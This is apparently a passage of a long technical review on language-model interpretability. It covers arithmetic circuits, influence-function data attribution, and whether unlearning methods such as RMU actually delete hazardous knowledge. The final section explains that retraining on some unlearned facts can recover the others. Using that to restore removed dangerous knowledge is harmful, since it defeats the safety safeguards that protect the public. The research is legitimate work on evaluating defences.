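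In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that switching off 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer, more than 99 percent of them, only lowered it to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group's combined output points towards the correct position on its circle. For 18 + 4, for example, the groups for periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to position 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by any of those numbers, and the group for period 2 points to "even".

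The model also uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It doesn't count around a circle of twelve, even though it represents the months as a circle. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from the question about August into an unrelated sum. The model then answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

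The model got 82 percent of such month questions right for steps of up to a year, and most of its errors came when the answer wrapped around into the next year. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October," the transplanted state still produced the right total (in this case 30) 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total back to a month. A test of final answers alone would have scored them only as failures.

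The researchers could also steer the model's answer by moving its state around the circles, but only by making the circles' signal about ten times stronger than normal. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the evidence "compelling, but incomplete". The evidence also comes from only one model.

### A rough size and a last digit

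Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 with the method from *Circuit Tracing*. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers whose parts are easier to interpret, then trace which parts affect which on a given prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One combines something near 36 with something near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other handles the last digits exactly, with a part that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

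The part for 6 and 9 is effectively an entry in a memorized addition table, but the model uses it in many places. It is also active when the model predicts when a measurement will end in a table of astronomical observations, and when it reads academic references. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and the model predicts that year partly by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which would not have happened if the model were just recalling a stored citation.

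When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is how people explain addition in the training data, but the tracing found no such steps. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it followed a procedure, or which one. The tracing is also limited, because it describes a substitute that only approximates the model.

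### Do many narrow rules make a skill?

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to odd answers is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics and also marks a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's smallest circle. A rule for answers between 90 and 100 does much the same job as the path for approximate size in Claude. Nikankin and colleagues consider circles only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that their method may be one of several that a model uses together. They still disagree about whether the parts are a loose collection of rules or components of one calculation. The 28 neurons in Llama are evidence for the second view in that model, because they are sorted neatly by period and shared between sums and calendar problems.

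Whether a model's way of adding counts as a procedure depends on the inputs it covers. Among the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 in which the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. If 36 + 59 were missing from the training data, the other 99 would still teach the model that the answer ends in 5, and nearby sums would teach it the approximate size. The model should then get 36 + 59 right, and its memorization score for that sum would be close to zero. A table of whole sums would have no entry for 36 + 59. A set of rules that correctly answers such missing sums is therefore a procedure, even if each rule is narrow and some are memorized, as in schoolbook addition.

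Unlike carrying, which works for numbers of any length, this method has a limited range. A circle with period 100 represents 95 and 195 identically, and a rule about answers in the nineties doesn't help with seven-digit numbers. The models in these studies treat numbers up to at least 361 as single tokens, and the researchers stayed within the single-token range. Longer numbers must need additional mechanisms. A transformer can learn a stricter method. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a transformer that was trained on addition and then verified completely, including on rare cases such as long chains of carries. General language models have had no comparable pressure to be exact.

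None of the studies of language models removed any sums from the training data, so they don't directly show that the models can solve sums they haven't seen. A table of memorized answers would also fit in a model. There are about 500,000 sums with a total of at most 1,000, and storing their answers would take about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about 0.02 percent of the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. The best evidence against a table is that switching off one rule makes the model worse at a whole family of sums at once.

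### What would a pure memorizer do?

Researchers also look for signs of general rules in the order in which a model learns. Jian and Manning (2026) recorded which words GPT-2 expected after different verbs as it trained. Verbs like "give" and "sell" became distinguishable as a group from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before the verbs within each group became distinguishable from one another. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns the abstract class before the individual verbs.

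Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested that conclusion on simulated learners that can only memorize. Each learner keeps a separate count for every verb of the words that have followed it, and no verb's counts affect another's. After $n$ observations of a verb, it estimates the probability of the next word $t$ as

$$\hat P(t)=\frac{\text{count}(t)+k}{n+kV},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words. The setting $k$ controls how strongly the learner reacts to one observation. If the first word it sees after "give" is "him", the estimated probability of "him" jumps from 0.1 to 9 percent when $k$ is 0.01, but only to 0.2 percent when $k$ is 1.

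Using the same criteria as Jian and Manning, Houghton and Kapatsinski could get either order of learning from these memorizers just by changing $k$.

| $k$ | Classes separate first | Individual verbs separate first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% of runs | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

(In the remaining runs, the two separations happened at the same time, or one never happened.) The criteria explain the order. Individual verbs count as separate once the average difference between them exceeds a fixed size. Classes count as separate once enough verbs are consistently closer to their own class than to the other, however small the differences are. In a learner that reacts strongly, the average difference exceeds the fixed size almost immediately, because each verb happens to have appeared with different words. In a learner that reacts weakly, every difference is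 tiny at first, but ranking the differences already shows which verbs belong together.

Jian and Manning had compared GPT-2 with a memorizer of this kind, which learned in the opposite order. But one memorizer with one setting isn't a sufficient control. Researchers would need to run the same measurement on memorizers with a wide range of settings, and accept a learning curve as evidence of abstraction only if none of them reproduces it. The simulations used invented verbs and two classes, and they don't show that GPT-2 is a memorizer, only that the order of learning can't settle whether it is. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be cleanly separated in a neural network, since part of what a model learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell".

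Some tests pass this control easily, such as accuracy on modular sums held out of training. The equivalent test for verbs would use a made-up verb. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children could give the plural of "wug", a word they had never heard before. After one sentence with a new verb, a pure memorizer raises the probability only of the word that followed the verb in that sentence. A learner that has formed a class of giving verbs should also raise the probability of words it has seen only after "give" and "sell".

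## What do the influential training documents reveal about recall and reasoning?

Training data can also help distinguish recall from reasoning. If a model recalls the height of Mount Everest, its answer should depend on documents that give the height. If it works out the slope of a line, its answer should depend on documents that show how to calculate slopes, even if those documents use different numbers.

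Retraining a model without a document would show whether the document matters, but this takes far too much computation for a large language model, even with the random subsets that Feldman and Zhang used. Researchers instead estimate the effect with an *influence score*, which they can calculate from a single trained model.

### Estimating the effect of one document

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over $N$ documents. At those weights, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction. Now make one document count slightly more by adding $\epsilon$ times its loss to the average. If $g$ is the gradient of that document's loss (the list of its slopes, one for each weight), the total slope is now $\epsilon g$ instead of zero, and the weights have to move until it is zero again. The Hessian $H$ describes how the slope changes as the weights move, so the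 weights must change by about

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g.$$

A question and the model's answer to it together form a *query*. Let $q$ be the gradient of the loss on the answer. The new weights change that loss by $q^\top\Delta\theta$, so the log-probability of the answer rises by $\epsilon\,q^\top H^{-1}g$. The influence score is this expression without the $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{I}(\text{document},\text{query})=q^\top H^{-1}g.$$

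Removing the document amounts to setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, so the predicted drop in log-probability is $\mathcal{I}/N$. A negative score means the document made the answer less likely.

A model with two weights shows how the Hessian affects the score. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 8 along the first weight and 0.02 along the second. The document's gradient is (0.4, 0.1) and the query's is (0.2, 0.1). Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.08 and 0.01, so the first weight seems to matter more. Dividing these products by the curvatures gives 0.01 and 0.5, for a score of 0.51 that comes almost entirely from the second weight. Many other documents constrain the first weight, but few depend on the second, so a single document can move the second much further.

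For a model with billions of weights, researchers have to approximate $H$, for example with K-FAC, which the curvature edit also uses. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a refined version, EK-FAC, to large language models.

### Shared documents for slopes, separate ones for facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to look for evidence of reasoning. If a model retrieves its answers, each answer should depend heavily on a few documents, and different questions should depend on different documents. If it applies a procedure, many documents should contribute a little each, and the same documents should help with every question that needs the procedure.

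The line through (79, 47) and (80, 25) has a slope of (25 − 47)/(80 − 79) = −22, and the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19) has a slope of −43. A page that explains the formula should help find both slopes, even if it contains neither answer. But a page about houseflies doesn't help with an unrelated factual question, such as when a library opened.

The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents sampled from that data, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. Each model had answered half its factual questions correctly. Both models were given the same 20 reasoning questions about slopes. The other 20 reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, and equations such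 as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. Each model could solve at least 80 percent of such problems when it wrote out its steps.

For every pair of questions, the researchers calculated how strongly the 5 million documents' scores for one question correlated with their scores for the other. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. They also wrote control questions that looked like reasoning problems but stated the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Scores for this control question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with scores for the real slope questions.

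Some pairs of unrelated questions also correlated, perhaps because of their wording or layout. For each type of question, Ruis and colleagues therefore set a threshold at the highest correlation with any question outside that type, then counted the pairs within the type that exceeded it.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
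| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

The signature is clear for slopes but weak for linear equations, where Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to superficial similarities. Layout also affected the correlations for slope questions. In the larger model, two answers that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. In the smaller model, two answers with the same slope, −22, but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55.

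### Answers for facts, formulas for slopes

For each question, Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 percent, for the answer. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30 percent with the 35B model, whose questions were more obscure. For the Mount Everest question, documents with the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the 7B model and never with the 35B model, even though they also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

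For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and all 20 with the 35B model, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. Only 20 different documents accounted for all of these cases. A worksheet on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums.

The formulas are better evidence that the model uses a procedure than the missing answers are. The sample contained answers to some of the individual steps, and most of those documents ranked lower. But a document that states 5 − 3 = 2 should have little influence even if the model has stored that fact, because so many other documents state it too, as with copies of the MIT licence. Repetition can't fully explain the lower rankings, though, since many documents also give the height of Everest, and some of them ranked at the top.

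The evidence is mixed on the prediction that reasoning draws a little on each of many documents. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually influenced reasoning less than factual recall. But in the 35B model, contrary to the prediction, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. To explain this, Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorizing it. They also say the result may be noise, because the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

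Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared among the top 50 for reasoning questions at least 50 times as often as chance would predict. But code was also over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the answers, and in the rankings for the control questions, so this result may not mean that models learn to reason from code.

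The study has several other limits. A sample of the training data could miss rare documents that contain the answers, although Ruis and colleagues doubt that the models relied on them for such simple arithmetic. The scores cover only the MLP weights, not attention. They also exclude the effects of fine-tuning, even though fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. The tasks are school exercises, so the results are weak evidence about how a model proves a theorem.

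### Removing a property and looking for it

Influence scores are only useful here if they identify the documents the model actually learned from. Ruis and colleagues tested this by retraining, but only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then again without the 2,000 highest-scoring ones. Accuracy was 38 percent, compared with 57 percent when they removed a random 2,000. Removing the top 2,000 by a simpler score that ignores curvature gave 43 percent, so most of the drop didn't depend on curvature.

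Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test on models trained from scratch. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, where the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

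To isolate the property, they ranked each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows the results for the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with words like "few" | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% |
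| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the same kind of pair | 26% |

A sentence picked at random from about 5 million would almost never be about a particular fact, so even 26 percent is far better than chance. But typically only two or three of the ten most influential sentences for a fact mention both of its parts. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences named only one part, such as Paris without France. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

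Some of these misses may still have taught the model something. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The scoring was also strict for facts. When one part of a fact was fairly rare, the researchers had removed sentences that mentioned only that part, but still counted such sentences as misses.

It was also hard to remove a fact completely. On facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, so the second model could still answer many questions without the sentences that linked the two parts. The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

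### Word matching can find facts better

A much simpler way to search for the source of an answer is to look for documents that share its words. BM25, a standard search method, does this without using the model, and gives extra weight to rare words. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, all ten of BM25's top sentences for reflexive pronouns had the property, compared with three in ten for the best influence method. BM25 did worse on facts, but mainly because comparing correct and incorrect versions left it with little to search for except the name of the answer.

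In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with the influence method TrackStar at a much larger scale. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters and searched all 365 million passages of its training data for the sources of about 5,400 facts. To measure how much a passage affected the model, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

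| Measure | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average of 1 ÷ rank of the first supporting passage | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Change in the answer's probability after one step on a top-ten passage | +0.83% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found influenced the model more. Some of those passages were only loosely related to the question. For example, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from an association between names and nationalities. Such a guess works for many people the model has learned nothing about, so a correct answer to a factual question may come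 from something closer to a general rule than to recall of the fact.

However, the extra training step measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage, not what it learned from that passage during training. A model that already knows a fact well has little left to learn from a passage about it. The test also favours TrackStar, because both influence scores and training steps use the passage's gradient. Chang and colleagues did find that, in larger models and later in training, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

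Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that influence scores can miss sources of an answer when many differently worded documents contain the same fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70 percent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, only 45 percent of EK-FAC's top 50 were right. BM25 did well in both cases, helped by the unusual function names.

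The problem lies partly in the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The left side is the gradient of the standard loss. The right side is the gradient of an alternative, the negative log-odds, multiplied by $1-p$. When $p$ is 0.99, that factor is 0.01, so the tokens a model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the standard score. The score also averages over the whole document, so hundreds of irrelevant tokens can outweigh a few important ones.

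Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The share of source documents they recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tested the changes on real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. With EK-FAC, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 30 to 46 percent.

This matters for the results from Ruis and colleagues, who used the standard loss on 512-token documents. If a model predicts the 2 in "5 − 3 = 2" with near certainty, that token's gradient is tiny, whether the model memorized the answer or calculated it. Documents containing answers to simple arithmetic may therefore have ranked too low. Repeating the experiment with the corrected loss would show how much of the contrast between facts and reasoning remains.

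### What an influence score leaves out

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before that point, and the formula breaks down if the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, as it may be. The usual fix is to replace $H$ with a version that can't have negative curvature and add a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. In the example with two weights, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 cuts the score from 0.51 to 0.09, almost entirely by shrinking the contribution of the flat weight. If rare memorized text lies mostly in flat directions, as the curvature edit suggested, the corrected scores will greatly understate its influence.

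The remedy also changes the question that the score answers. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the corrected score approximates the response of the finished model to a small adjustment. In the notation of *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), the adjusted model minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{v}D\big(h_\theta(x_v),h_{\theta_0}(x_v)\big)+\epsilon L_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

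Here $\theta_0$ stands for the finished weights and $L_i$ for the loss on the document. The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on its training data, and the last penalizes changes in its weights. So the score estimates how the finished model would change if one document counted slightly more or less in the loss, while the model stayed close to its current behavior. This can differ greatly from the effect of leaving the document out of training from the start. For example, a textbook page might help a model learn slopes early in training but make no difference to the finished model.

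Estimating the influence of a group of documents is a separate problem because, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out, the standard method just adds up the members' scores. If there are two copies of the mislabelled cat, removing either one changes little but removing both erases the wrong label, and adding their separate effects can't capture that. Near-duplicates can also hide memorization from a measure of a document's influence on itself, so *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) recommends looking at the influence of all the other documents as well. A procedure learned from thousands of documents is an extreme case, since no single document may matter even though together they are essential.

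Retraining with different starting weights or a different order of documents can change an answer by itself, so the effect of removing a single document is hard to measure even with unlimited compute. Ruis and colleagues also found that, for the 36 questions both of their models answered, the two sets of document scores had an average correlation of only 0.02. They take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents. But other research has found that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, so the low correlation may instead come from noise that makes the scores unreliable.

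### Removing sixty thousand sentences

The best reply to these objections is to remove a whole group of influential sentences and retrain the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to find out how a model learns a construction from sentences that don't contain it.

Researchers trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each grammatical phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by how much they influenced the model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical versions of test sentences. They set aside the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 percent of the data), and retrained. To limit the effect of chance, they kept the same starting weights and sentence order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same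 length and with similarly common words.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than random removal did, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing the sentences influential for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on the others.

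The influential sentences resembled the test sentences mainly in structure. Their word similarity was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random group. But for the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could compare structures, the influential sentences met the construction's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. In one test, the model has to prefer "her" to "herself" at the end of "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her". One influential sentence was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him." Like the test sentence, it has a pronoun inside a "that" clause, but the two share almost no words.

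Related phenomena also shared more of their influential sentences, 11.7 percent on average, compared with 5.8 percent for unrelated phenomena and about 2.5 percent expected for two random sets of this size. Ruis and colleagues found a similar pattern for slopes, where one document helped with many questions of the same kind, but here retraining confirmed that the documents mattered.

Most of the largest drops were on constructions the models had barely learned. On one of them, the models were right only 55 percent of the time before any removal, where guessing would give 50. The removal may have disturbed a weak preference there rather than a rule. The filters may also have missed some sentences that contained the construction. Because the researchers removed sentences in bulk, the experiment supports the ranking as a whole but not the score of any particular sentence.

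Removing influential training examples doesn't always have the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models and studied their tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence scores to select the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most, and the 2.5 percent predicted to weaken it most. Deleting these examples or counting them double had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores therefore identified examples relevant to the behaviour but didn't predict the effect of removing them. These results may differ from those of Dai and colleagues because fine-tuning starts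 from a model that has already learned much of the behaviour.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small language model less toxic by removing the tenth of its training documents that most influenced toxic output. Toxicity fell by no more than 10 percent. When the researchers instead targeted clusters of influential tokens within documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. The problem was removing whole documents, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the important evidence in a document is often in a few tokens.

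### How far the signature survives

The best-supported part of the signature is that when a model uses a procedure, its answers to different questions draw on shared documents. The slope questions show this most clearly. Retraining experiments on grammar also support it, though they test a different kind of skill in much smaller models. The pattern is weaker for two-step sums and largely absent for linear equations. The 35B model still solved at least 80 percent of the linear equations, so a model can be good at a task without showing the signature.

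Influence rankings are better at showing that a model recalled an answer than at showing that it didn't. If a document that states an obscure answer ranks near the top out of millions, the model probably depends on it. But if no such document ranks highly, the model may still have stored the answer, because repetition, confident predictions and irrelevant tokens can all lower the source's rank. So the absence of answers from the top-ranked documents for sums is weak evidence that a model calculates them. The neuron experiments, in which switching off one rule damaged a whole family of sums, provide better evidence on that question.

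A more decisive test would apply the method of Sindlinger and colleagues to slope questions. Researchers could train one model without any documents that explain how to calculate a slope, and another without the documents containing answers to particular slope questions. If the model learns a procedure, removing the explanations should worsen its answers to all slope questions, including those with new numbers, while removing the documents with answers should make almost no difference.

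## Does unlearning delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model?

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses chosen knowledge. The curvature edit used no list of what to remove, and it made OLMo-2 recite less text of every kind. A developer worried about one dangerous subject needs a more selective method. The developer starts with a *forget set*, the data whose content the model should lose, and a *retain set*, the data on which performance should stay the same. Unlearning succeeds if performance on the forget set falls to the level of a model that never learned it, without changing performance on the retain set.

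The obvious way to check unlearning is to train a second model from scratch without the data to be forgotten and compare the two. That takes about as much compute as training the original, so most researchers just check for a low score on test questions. On questions with four options, however, a model that never learned the subject may score above 25 percent by ruling out implausible answers, so a model whose score falls to 25 percent may have lost more than it should. A low score also doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone from the weights. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reserve the term "true forgetting" for a model that matches the retrained one, as distinct from a model that only stops giving the answers or whose internal representation of the material gets weaker.

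### Facts, procedures and general skills

Breaking into a computer network requires facts, such as which version of a program has a known flaw. It also requires field-specific procedures, such as reading compiled code, and general skills such as programming and planning. Unlearning can reasonably target the facts and perhaps some of the procedures. But programming and planning have so many harmless uses that they belong in the retain set, even though the attack would fail without them.

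*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of dangerous knowledge, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing hazardous knowledge, experts wrote questions about material that leads up to it or lies close to it. They held back another 122 biology questions as too sensitive. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute.

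Most WMDP questions test stored facts. Some of the cybersecurity questions test a procedure, such as finding the input that makes a short program return a particular value. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model could plan and carry out a long piece of work. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary steps. I would qualify the first claim, because a user can supply missing facts in the prompt, and OLMo-2 could still use supplied text after the curvature edit.

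### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Newer methods do better, but many of them build on it. RMU acts on the list of numbers that one fairly early layer produces for each token, which I will call the token's state. It picks a random direction $\mathbf u$ of length 1, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to minimize

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\lVert M(t)-c\,\mathbf u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\lVert M(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2 .$$

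Here $M(t)$ is the state of token $t$ in the model being changed, and $M_0(t)$ is its state in a frozen copy of the original. The first term pulls the state of every token in hazardous text towards the same distant point, $c\,\mathbf u$. The second keeps the states of tokens in ordinary text near their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, $\mathbf u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with the state (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the first term, and training moves its state towards the target. An ordinary token whose state drifts from (1, 2) to (1, 3) adds 1 to the second term, and training moves its state back. So the later layers get large, meaningless numbers for hazardous text and can do little with them.

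For the forget set, the researchers collected scientific papers and computer code related to the test topics. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set because harmless text on the same subjects tended to reteach the model the knowledge they were trying to remove. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. The table shows percent accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

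| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

WMDP scores fell most of the way to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and MMLU scores hardly moved. But the MMLU average is a poor measure of damage in related subjects. Zephyr-7B kept its accuracy on college biology and computer science but dropped sharply on introductory virology and computer security. If all 57 subjects counted equally, losing 30 points in each of two subjects would lower the average by only about one point.

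Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's internal states, and it did only slightly better than guessing. Deletion would explain this result, but RMU changes the weights of just three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers are still there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

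Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the training data would have been different, and so would the trained weights. After true removal, the weights should no longer depend on which year is correct. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, this means that

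$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Suppose the unlearned facts include that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Retraining on the first fact can't teach the model the second. If the model couldn't date Pac-Man before retraining but can afterwards, the date must have stayed in its weights, and unlearning had only suppressed it.

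Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can also restore unrelated ones if unlearning blocked them all in the same way. RMU, for instance, pushes the model's internal representations of all hazardous text towards a single point. Retraining on some of the facts reverses that push, which makes the others accessible again.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the test. Besides RMU, they tried a method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and another that trains the model on wrong answers. They measured the result as

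$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods, when unlearning had cost no more than 5 percent of accuracy on the retain set. That was true for dates of historical events, for MMLU questions and for a filtered version of WMDP.

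Even after perfect deletion, the recovery rate would be above zero, because the model could still guess. If the original model scores 70 percent and guessing scores 25 percent, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would then mean an accuracy of about 62 percent, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

Two checks support the test. In the first, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on some of them after training on the others, so the facts were close to independent. In the second, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, to make sure the facts stayed in the model. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent.

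Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment with historical dates, RMU cut accuracy on the retain set, the knowledge the model was supposed to keep, to 25 percent. Retraining still largely restored the dates RMU was meant to remove, so the model had not lost them.

Facts learned in later fine-tuning were easier to remove. For invented birthdays, the recovery rate was high with RMU but below 35 percent with the other two methods, and guessing alone gives at least 25 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes. Testing unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well it removes knowledge from the original training.

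Facts that return in this test must have been in the weights, but a failure to return doesn't prove that the facts were deleted. If a method hid each fact behind a separate obstacle, removing some of the obstacles wouldn't expose the facts behind the others.

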